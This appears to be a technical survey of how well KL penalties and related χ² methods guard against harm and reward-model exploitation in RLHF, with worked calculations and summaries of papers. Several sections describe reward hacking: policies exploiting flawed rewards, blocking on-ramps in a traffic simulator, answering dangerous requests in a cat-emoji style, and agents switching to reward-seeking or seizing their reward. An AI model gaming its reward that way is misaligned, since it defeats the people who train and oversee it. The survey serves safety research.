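When the KL divergence from the reference policy is 1 nat, a type of harmful response that the reference policy gives once in a million times can make up nearly one in ten of the trained policy's responses. If the reference policy gives it once in a billion times, the limit only falls to 5.9%. The divergence alone can't guarantee a tighter limit, because a policy can reach these figures exactly by multiplying the probability of every harmful response by the same factor and scaling down the rest equally. Whether training produces such a policy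 depends on the reward.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) says that a KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. That is true only for very small divergences. To guarantee that a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy stays below one in a thousand, the divergence must be under about 0.006 nats. At 8 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues once used as a target, the response's probability could be as high as 63%.

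Other ways of using the divergence give weaker guarantees. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to limit the rise in the probability of harm to √(K/2). This allows a rise of 71 percentage points at 1 nat and sets no limit from 2 nats upwards.

The divergence also has to be measured over whole responses. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports divergences between 0.0029 and 0.0071 for models trained on maths problems. If 0.0071 nats is the divergence for a whole response, the probability of a one-in-a-million response can rise to at most 0.12%. If it is an average per token, a 500-token response has a divergence of about 3.6 nats, and the limit rises to 30%.

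An average over prompts can hide a similar problem. If the divergence averages 0.1 nats, it may be 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the others. On that one prompt, a one-in-a-million response could appear 76% of the time.

### When the reward has a limited range

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, so it can be small even if a few responses have become enormously more likely. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) studies how to stop a model from reproducing protected works. It shows that if the log-ratio between the model and a safe model is nearly always close to its average, the model's probability of any event is at most a fixed multiple of the safe model's, plus a small remainder.

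A bounded reward directly limits the log-ratio between the optimal policy and the reference. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β)/Z. If rewards span a range R, Z is at least e^(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward, so no probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(R/β). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses this limit and the corresponding lower limit, that no probability can shrink by more than the same factor. The lower limit keeps useful responses, such as a clarifying question, from disappearing altogether.

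For R = 5 and β = 1, the factor is 148, so the probability of a one-in-a-million response stays below 0.015%. This is a far stronger guarantee than the divergence gives. But the limit rises to 2.2% at β = 0.5, and below about β = 0.36 it exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

Developers can keep the reward within a fixed range by clipping the reward model's scores. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping may introduce a new error when real outcomes can be extreme. In their example, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one if its reward counted both the same.

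Another option is a penalty that grows faster than KL divergence when the policy makes rare responses much more likely. The χ² divergence takes the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, averages the square of that ratio over the reference policy's responses, and subtracts one. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 9.5% gives a KL divergence of 1 nat but a χ² divergence of about 9,000. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting an unreliable reward, and they build a version of DPO around the χ² divergence. They prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model and some further assumptions, the resulting policy competes with any policy that the data covers well and is never much worse than the reference policy.

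Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same divergence to bound the reward error itself. Their bound is the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution multiplied by √(1 + χ²). In the bread example at β = 0.25, if the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses, the root-mean-square error is 0.16 and the multiplier is 31, giving a bound of 4.9, almost exactly the policy's average error. The KL divergence is 6.7 nats, less than the target Ziegler and colleagues used.

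### Whether the reference policy is harmless

All these limits on harmful responses depend on b, which developers rarely know. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nobody can compute the exact probability of a harmful output in general, because there are too many possible responses to check. Sampling usually fails to show that the probability is above zero, because harmful outputs are so rare in models trained to avoid them.

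Sampling can show that b, the reference model's probability of giving a harmful response to a prompt, is not high, but this takes many samples. A developer who sees no harm in 10,000 responses to a prompt can be 99% confident that b is below about 0.046%. With a KL divergence of 1 nat, a probability of 0.046% could still rise to 19%. Showing at the same confidence that b is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million harmless responses to that one prompt.

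The reference policy may also be less trustworthy than the people it learned from. Cohen and colleagues distinguish a trusted policy, such as the conduct of the people who wrote the training data, from a model that imitates it. The people might never do a certain harmful thing, while the imitator assigns it a 1% probability because of uncertainty about their behaviour. A trained policy could then do it 10% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from the imitator. Its divergence from the people's conduct would be infinite, even though the people and the trained policy were both close to the imitator.

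### What each group can lose

Each group g has its own utility V_g, and so its own error X_g = r − V_g. The argument about average utility works for any utility, so group g's average utility falls by at most σ_g²/(2β), where σ_g is the sub-Gaussian parameter of X_g under the reference policy.

Suppose 70% of people get 2 units of utility from response A and none from response B, and the other 30% get the reverse. Everyone chooses with sharpness s = 1. The pooled choices favour A 65% of the time, so the reward for A is 0.63 higher than the reward for B. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the optimal policy gives A 65% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 0.1.

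For the minority, A should be 2 units behind and the reward puts it 0.63 ahead, so the error differs by 2.63 between the two responses. With only two responses, equally likely, σ_g is half that difference, or 1.31. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Whose utility | Change at β = 1 | Largest possible fall at β = 1 | Change at β = 0.1 | Largest possible fall at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
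| Everyone's average | +0.12 | 0.004 | +0.40 | 0.04 |
| Majority | +0.30 | 0.23 | +1.00 | 2.3 |
| Minority | −0.30 | 0.86 | −1.00 | 8.6 |

An almost perfect guarantee on average utility does not protect the minority. At β = 0.1, average utility cannot fall by more than 0.04, and it actually rises by 0.40, but the minority loses almost all of the 1.00 it had under the reference policy. The limit on the minority's own loss is 8.6, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the minority had to lose. The same is true for any β below 0.86.

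More accurate labels would not solve this. The two groups' preferences are 4 apart, so their error differences must add up to at least 4, whatever gap the reward puts between A and B. No single reward can therefore bring σ_g below 1 for both groups. To protect the minority, a developer has to either use a larger β, which also slows improvement for the majority, or give the groups different policies.

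The calculation also assumes that reward and utility are measured on the same scale, because otherwise subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Suppose the minority preferred B by 20 units instead of 2. The pooled choices would still favour A 62% of the time, so the labels would look much the same, but the minority's limit at β = 1 would rise from 0.86 to 52. As in the earlier 60/40 example, a developer therefore cannot work out σ_g from the labels.

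### When training misses the optimum

Real training does not find the exact optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes PPO as an approximate optimiser with many components, including the fitted reward model, sampling and variance control.

The limit on average utility requires only that the trained policy's reward after the penalty is at least as high as the reference policy's. If the trained policy's reward after the penalty is lower by δ, the limit rises to σ²/(2β) + δ.

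A developer can also bound the loss of utility from measurements, without the theory of the optimum. If average reward has risen by G and the divergence is K, average utility has fallen by at most σ√(2K) − G. With σ = 1, K = 8 nats and a measured gain of 3, average utility could still have fallen by as much as 1. The bound holds whatever algorithm produced the policy, but it still requires a value for σ.

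The limit based on the reward's range is much more fragile. With R = 5 and β = 1, a one-in-a-million response has a probability of at most 0.015% at the optimum. If training ends with a penalised reward 0.1 below the best possible, the identity used earlier to derive the optimal policy implies that the trained policy is 0.1 nats from the optimum. That is enough to raise the response's probability to 2.4%, about 160 times the limit.

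Implementation details can also weaken the penalty. Tang and colleagues describe a common practice of clipping extreme log-ratios in the estimated divergence to keep training stable. The extreme values come from the responses whose probability has grown most, and these are the increases it is most important to discourage. If a one-in-a-million response now appears 10% of the time, its log-ratio is 11.5 and it should add 1.15 nats to the divergence. Clipping at 5 reduces this to 0.5 nats, less than half the intended amount.

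### The reference policy as a moral baseline

All these guarantees compare the trained policy with the reference policy. Harm is measured as a decline from the reference policy's behaviour, so any harm the reference policy already does isn't counted. If the reference policy gives dangerous medical advice in 5% of replies, a trained policy that does the same has caused no harm by this measure. The same applies to values inherited from pretraining. If the reference policy serves a group badly, the guarantees ensure only that the trained policy won't serve that group much worse.

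The baseline also makes inaction look safe. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference policy and the largest possible fall in true reward shrinks towards zero, but people who would have benefited from a better policy miss out on that benefit. Someone who thinks a developer owes users accurate answers will not accept "no worse than before" as a definition of harmlessness.

Developers also choose the reference policy, and they can change it. With σ = 1 and β = 1, one round of training can lower average utility by at most 0.5. But if a developer trains for four rounds on the same reward and resets the reference policy each time, the effect is the same as one round at β = 0.25, and the limit rises to 2. The developer could therefore report a limit of 0.5 for every round while the total loss grew to several times that.

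Still, there are good reasons to use the reference policy as the baseline. A developer can test it before training begins, whereas nobody can sample from an ideal policy. The developer can also usually release the reference policy instead of the trained one, so a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be also limits how much people could lose from the decision to train further. That limit is useful even to someone who thinks the reference policy is bad.

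Cohen and colleagues also ask only that the trusted baseline policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. A model that writes dull essays may be a good baseline for limiting instructions on making poisons, as long as it almost never gives any. But if it already misunderstood some people's dialect, it would be a poor baseline for judging whether training had made the model fair to them.

A developer could therefore use different baselines for different harms. For dangerous instructions, the reference policy may be an adequate baseline once tests have shown how rarely it gives them. For the treatment of a group, the developer could instead use a minimum standard that members of the group helped to set. The average-utility argument extends to this standard. If the reference policy gives the group an average utility of 0.4 and the standard is 0.7, the trained policy could be as much as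 0.3 + σ_g²/(2β) below the standard. Raising β can shrink only the second term. To remove the shortfall of 0.3, the developer needs a better reference policy or training that raises the group's average utility.

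## Where the guarantee fails

The limits on lost utility and on rare harm all assume something about the reward error, the preference data or the reference policy. Researchers have built cases in which one of these assumptions is false and the KL penalty gives little protection, sometimes while the divergence is close to zero. (Worked figures without a named source are original calculations.)

### Errors with heavy tails

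The limit of σ²/(2β) on lost utility needs extreme errors to be very rare under the reference policy. They are not rare enough if the error X is heavy-tailed, which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(kt) × P(X > t) → ∞ as t grows, for every k > 0.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To build one, choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of the responses that score above it to c/t, and scale the others down equally. The boosted responses each score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average reward, and c can be any number. The divergence is roughly

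(c/t) × log( 1 / P(r > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose every response has the same utility, and the probability of an error above t under the reference policy is 1/t³ for t of at least 1. The average error under that policy is then 1.5. The table shows policies that raise the probability of an error above t to 1/√t. As t increases in the table, the average error grows while the KL divergence from the reference policy falls.

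| Threshold t | Responses above t, reference policy | Responses above t, new policy | Average error | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average error by 150 would cost at least 145 nats.

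The proof also applies to language models because each token only extends the text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each whole response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then work out the token probabilities that produce the new distribution.

They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference has almost the same average utility, so almost all of the gain in reward is error. People can also end up worse off. For example, if a response with error X has utility −X/2, its reward is X/2, and the policy in the third row raises average reward by about 750 while lowering average utility by the same amount.

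Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β, because the sum Z in the rule for the best policy is infinite. The outcome of training then depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think that the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together, in which case utility could rise too. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme each exploit is. To raise the reward at a fixed divergence, it can make the exploits more extreme and offset the added divergence by lowering quality or exploiting less often. Once the reward is high, lowering quality loses less reward than exploiting less often.

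The earlier theorem that average utility grows without limit as β falls requires the reward's error to be light-tailed and independent of utility, and independence is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues consider a reward whose error averages zero at every level of utility and is noisy only where utility is between −1 and 1. Selecting ever higher rewards then picks responses from that range. The paper gives the limit of average utility as zero, though it works out at 1, the top of the range. Either way, average utility stops growing, even though the reward is unbiased and its error is light-tailed.

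### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling and a smaller one from OpenAssistant. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Two of the three distributions looked roughly normal. The third, Starling's scores on random tokens, was ambiguous because of an outlier, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's output. Light-tailed rewards imply light-tailed errors unless heavy tails in the error and in utility cancel out.

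A sample of n sequences cannot reveal errors much rarer than one in n, so the researchers also used an optimiser to search for token sequences with very high scores. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and the Llama model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is the opposite of the pattern in the table. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both reward models are now old.

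A language model has finitely many possible responses, so its errors have an upper limit. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if that limit is very high and the errors are heavy-tailed below it.

The obvious repair is to clip the reward, because the result does not apply to bounded rewards. But as described earlier, a clipped reward gives a moderate loss and a ruinous one the same value. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has, because errors in practice probably depend on utility even when they are light-tailed.

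### Too few comparisons where the policy is heading

A reward model can also be wrong because people compared few responses of the relevant kind. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient. If the compared responses came from the reference policy, it is

coverage(π) = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

using the χ² divergence introduced earlier. A higher coefficient means worse coverage. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives one response has a coefficient of 1,000 if the reference policy gives that response once in a thousand times, and a million if it does so once in a million times. The KL divergence only doubles between these two cases, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

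The coefficient matters because it also limits the reward error on a new policy's responses. With ε for the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, the 2026 bound by Tang and colleagues, given earlier, becomes

ε × √coverage(π).

The possible error therefore grows with the square root of the coefficient, while the KL divergence is at most the coefficient's logarithm. As a policy moves toward responses that the data covers poorly, the error can grow faster than the KL penalty.

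The χ² divergence grows faster than the possible error. If a policy exactly maximises average reward minus βχ², the argument used earlier for the KL penalty gives

change in average V ≥ βχ² − √(Var(X) × χ²) ≥ −Var(X)/(4β),

where Var(X) is the ordinary variance of the error under the reference policy. This looks like the earlier limit, but the demanding parameter σ has gone. In the bread example, the error's standard deviation is 0.16, while σ is 1.34. The difference shows up in the best policies under each penalty:

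| β | Share of C, KL penalty | Average utility, KL penalty | Share of C, χ² penalty | Average utility, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.19 | 0.2% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.89 | 0.4% | 1.24 |
| 0.25 | 98% | −0.94 | 0.7% | 1.48 |
| 0.05 | 100% | −1.00 | 2.7% | 1.43 |

The same β does not mean the same strength under both penalties, so the rows are not a like-for-like comparison. But no β brings the KL-penalised policy above about 1.20. Once it strongly favours the accurate answer A, it has also started to produce C, the answer with invented citations.

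A χ² penalty would also limit the damage from the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier table. Their variance is 0.75, so at β = 1 average utility could fall by at most 0.19. The penalty would not help if the variance were infinite.

### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues build the stronger penalty into DPO by changing how the loss computes the implicit reward. With z = π(y)/π_ref(y), ordinary DPO uses β log z. Their method, χPO, uses

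β (z + log z).

The z comes from the χ² divergence and the log z from the KL divergence. The method keeps the KL term because the best policy under a χ² penalty alone can give a response zero probability, and the response's reward can't then be recovered from its probability. The method also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in each pair.

The change makes the policy move much less for the same fitted reward. Suppose β = 1 and the fitted reward is 5 higher for one response than for another whose probability has not changed. The higher-reward response must then be 148 times as likely as under the reference policy if DPO is used, but only 4.5 times as likely if χPO is used.

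For any policy that one might hope to match, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in average utility by a sum of three terms. Up to constants, these are

ε√coverage + β × coverage + ε²/β,

where the coefficient is that of the policy to be matched. The first term is the uncertainty about that policy, the second is what the penalty costs by holding training back, and the third is what the trained policy can still gain from errors. The comparable bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, however well the data cover the good ones.

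The χPO paper illustrates the difference between DPO and χPO with four responses. The reference policy gives a decent response half the time and a worthless one nearly half the time. The other two, one excellent and one worthless, are so rare that the data may include neither. The reward model will rate one of this rare pair as excellent, but it may be the wrong one. With a small β, DPO then puts a large share of its probability on that wrong response. With a large β, it keeps giving the common worthless response. χPO can move towards the decent response without putting much probability on either rare one. When β is small enough, DPO in this example also lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, even the preferred ones, as described earlier.

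The researchers tested both methods on summaries of forum posts, with a model of 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are win rates against a baseline, averaged over three training runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
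| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Both methods do best in the top row, the standard setting for DPO, and the difference between them there is within the noise. The experiment shows that χPO loses far less quality than DPO when β is too small or training goes on too long, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO. This is partly expected, since χPO applies a stronger penalty at the same β, and its policies stayed closer to the reference. The robustness is still useful to a developer who has no reliable measure of true quality and so cannot tell which setting is best.

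The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the language model can represent the ideal policy, and implicit rewards stay within a known range. The number of comparisons that the bound requires grows with e^(4R), where R is the range of true rewards. For R = 5, this factor is about 485 million, so the theorem describes how the method scales but is no guide to how many labels a developer should buy. Huang and colleagues attribute this kind of exponential factor to the Bradley–Terry model itself. They also prove that no method can give the same kind of guarantee when preferences can run in cycles, as they may in a divided population.

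χPO also makes it harder to train a model to give good responses that were previously rare. The KL penalty allows a response to become up to e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, while χPO's penalty limits this factor to roughly 1 + R/β. If the reference policy gives an excellent response once in a million times, χPO will leave it rare even when the reward is accurate. A developer who wants new behaviour must then put it into the reference policy in some other way, or collect comparisons that cover it.

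### Low average error and a bad optimum

Lukas (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises a proof by six researchers that testing a reward model until its average error is tiny may not be enough to solve these problems. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with a low average error on it leads to a policy with low regret, meaning that the policy's utility is close to the best achievable. They use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has a low average error but its best policy has high regret.

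The construction uses a reward model that is correct except on a bad response that is rare in the training data. Because the response is rare, the reward model can overrate it enormously and still have a low average error. Lukas describes a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests, but whose reward model was trained on almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. If the reward model happens to score that style highly, the chatbot will learn to answer dangerous requests that way.

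A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose every ordinary response has a reward and a utility of 0, a bad response has a utility of −10, and β = 1. The table shows what it takes to make the bad response half of all replies, which lowers average utility to −5:

| How often the reference policy gives the bad response | Reward it needs | Average size of the reward error under the reference policy |
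|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand | 6.9 | 0.017 |
| Once in a million | 13.8 | 0.000024 |
| Once in a billion | 20.7 | 0.00000003 |

To outweigh the KL penalty on a rare bad response, the mistaken reward needs to grow only with the logarithm of the response's rarity, while its effect on the average error shrinks almost in proportion to the response's probability. The rarer the response, the more easily a test can miss the error. This is consistent with the σ²/(2β) limit, because one huge error makes σ large even when the average error is low. The theorem that Lukas reports for RLHF covers reward models fitted to comparisons and policies trained with a KL penalty. It requires only that each prompt has some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. This condition probably holds in practice, since a language model puts most of its probability on a tiny fraction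 of possible responses.

Broader training data helps up to a point. If the data give every response some probability, a low enough average error is always safe, even with a penalty. But without a penalty, the error level that guarantees safety depends on the probability of the rarest response, which makes it unreachable for a language model. A developer can't always fix the problem by choosing better data, either. If there are a thousand separate styles of harmful answer, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of any dataset, so an error of 10 on that style would add at most 0.01 to the average. When there are enough separate bad policies, every training distribution is provably unsafe.

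These are worst-case results, because a distribution counts as unsafe if even one disastrous reward model exists, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and offers the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses. That seems right. The results show that a low average error on held-out data does not guarantee safety, but they don't show how often the failure happens. A developer can look for the failure by collecting labels on what the policy produces during training, since an exploited response soon stops being rare there. This requires continual annotation, and if the policy is already in use, harm may have begun by the time the failure is found.

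### When a flawed reward still helps

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose that a flawed reward is good enough to use if it correlates with true utility on the reference policy's behaviour. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a reward has lower true utility than the reference policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator rewards average vehicle speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, but a trained policy blocks the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up the cars already on the motorway and strands the cars waiting to join.

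Write ρ for the correlation, Δr and ΔV for the changes in average reward and utility from the reference policy, and sd for a standard deviation under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔV/sd(V) ≥ (1/ρ) × [ Δr/sd(r) − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

The reward is the sum of a part that follows utility and a misleading part that does not. The misleading part can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²) to the gain in reward, so any gain beyond that must reflect a gain in utility.

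In the bread example, the correlation between reward and utility is 0.95 because C is so rare under the reference policy. With the KL penalty at β = 1, the formula guarantees that average utility rises by at least 0.17, and it actually rises by 0.19. At β = 0.25, the formula allows a fall of up to 1.98, and the actual fall is 1.94. A developer could therefore tell these two policies apart by using the correlation and the χ² divergence together, but not by using the correlation alone.

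The theorem can be used to test a policy after training, but it does not guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general, partly because an agent that acts over many steps may be unable to reach good states without also reaching bad ones. But for a model that gives a single response and can represent any policy, the best policy under a χ² penalty with a large enough β changes each probability in proportion to how far the reward is above or below average. Average utility then rises by Cov(r, V)/(2β), which is positive whenever reward and utility are positively correlated.

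The correlation between reward and utility has to hold among responses to the same prompt. A reward might be higher for answers to easy questions than to hard ones, and so correlate well with utility across a dataset, while ranking the answers to each question backwards. Training can change only the answers, so a developer who measured the correlation over the whole dataset would be misled.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a flawed reward from a small reward model and treated a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Using a penalty mattered much more than which one was used. The two penalised figures are medians over five runs and lie within the spread of the KL runs, so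 they are only slight evidence that χ² is better here.

A penalty on each separate action did worse where small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by the usual measure, but the simulated patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Even the best KL penalty on actions left the true reward slightly below the reference policy's, while penalising changes in the states reached raised it well above that level. The two approaches are the same for a chatbot that gives one reply, but they differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools. Penalising changes in states takes more work, because developers have to train an additional network to estimate how far the visited states have changed.

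### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the correlation condition into a training objective. They consider every true utility that has correlation ρ with the reward, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. Up to a change of scale, the policy maximises

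ρ × Δr/sd(r) − √(1 − ρ²) × √( χ² − (Δr/sd(r))² ).

Part of any move away from the reference policy goes towards responses with higher rewards, and the formula subtracts this part before charging for the rest. Only the rest can exploit what the correlation leaves open. In the bread example at β = 0.25, the formula gives a fall in average utility of 1.94, which matches the true fall. (With only three responses, the least favourable utility and the actual one coincide.)

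Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across five environments, and that its performance varied less as the true correlation changed. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method also identifies the least favourable weights, so a developer can see which feature the policy is most exposed to. This would be harder with a language model's reward, which has no short list of agreed features.

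The developer has to choose ρ. Measuring it requires trustworthy judgments of utility on a sample of responses, and those judgments have all the problems of preference labels. The protection is false if the developer sets ρ too high, and the policy hardly changes if they set it too low. The same trade-off led Yan and colleagues to mix the worst case with a best estimate instead of planning for the worst case alone. No choice of ρ helps with responses that the reference policy never gives, because a correlation measured on that policy's behaviour places no limit on the utility of those responses.

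### A reference policy that only predicts

The remaining weak point is the reference policy. A model that imitates trusted people may assign some probability to harmful actions they would never take. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent can exploit this, especially in new situations.

Their argument uses an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones:

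1. Take a simple event that has never happened in the data.
2. For every explanation of how people behave, there is another that matches it exactly until the event and then switches to pursuing high reward.
3. The second explanation is longer only by the description of the event, the reward and the switch.
4. The two have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can change their relative weight.
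5. Once the event happens, the predictor must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability that depends on the length of that extra description.
6. An agent held close to the predictor can adopt the behaviour for a single, limited charge and then continue with it indefinitely.

If the extra description takes 20 bits, the predictor gives the switch a weight of at least about one in a million, so the agent can make the switch with a KL divergence of about 14 nats. That figure does not depend on how careful the people were or how long the agent continues afterwards. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

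For the result to be dangerous, very high reward must also go with bad outcomes, and the agent must be clever enough to find the behaviour. Cohen and colleagues defend the first condition by citing earlier work on agents that seize control of their own reward. That fear is reasonable for a powerful agent acting in the world, but less obviously relevant to a model that writes one summary at a time.

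The idealised predictor also cannot exist as a program, and real language models only loosely resemble it. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full, but they fine-tuned a language model on an imperfect reward in a simulated conversation, with a fixed limit on its total divergence. The policy found a simple and unhelpful pattern, used much of the permitted divergence to switch to it, and then continued it with little further divergence. This supports the claim that a small divergence can be enough to change behaviour lastingly, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the claim that the policies with the highest reward are simple.

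They still consider KL divergence better than total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved regardless of where it went. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions with the highest reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. KL divergence at least keeps an outcome impossible if the reference policy gives it zero probability. They propose making the reference policy assign zero probability more often.

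A cautious predictor would keep a set of plausible models of the trusted people and give each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose three models assign a harmful action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%. An ordinary predictor that weights them equally would give the action 2%, but the cautious one gives it 0%. If the set includes the true description of the people, the cautious probability is never higher than theirs. A policy's divergence from the cautious reference is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting its divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from them.

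The cautious probabilities usually add up to less than one because the models disagree. Cohen and colleagues use the missing probability as a signal to stop and ask a person for help. Earlier work proves that the need for help fades over time, but people have to remain available. The agent might also be unable to act at all in an unfamiliar situation, and the approach may hold a system back from doing much better than the people it learned from. Most importantly, nobody yet knows how to build such a reference policy for a language model. Training several models and comparing their predictions would be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same thing.

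## What training runs show about optimising a flawed reward

The counterexamples show how a KL penalty can fail, but not how often ordinary training fails that way. To find out, researchers have to track the true quality of the model's outputs throughout a training run, which would take far more human judgments than they can afford. Most experiments therefore use a large reward model in place of human judges.

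### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and plotted the proxy and gold scores against the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy.

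The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants fitted separately for each method. The gain in gold score was close to

d(a − b d) when choosing the best of n responses, and
d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. The formulas imply that the gains disappear at different rates (original calculations):

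| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of peak gain, best of n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same change in reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The last column therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is safer.

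"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold score mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Under fairly mild assumptions, random noise in the proxy would slow the rise in gold score but never reverse it. Larger proxies and more labels both led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

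### What the KL penalty did to the curve

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty (β = 0). When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. Penalised policies settled at an earlier point on the same curve, so the researchers compare the penalty to early stopping, which means ending training before the proxy score has finished rising. At a given divergence, penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

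This is consistent with the guarantees described earlier, which limit how far utility can fall but do not ensure that a penalised policy will be better than an unpenalised one at the same distance. It also means that the penalty is most useful when β happens to stop the policy near the peak, which cannot be located from the proxy score.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weaker penalties, it peaked after the model had seen only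 a quarter of the data. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards instead of an ever wider one, was less prone to this decline.

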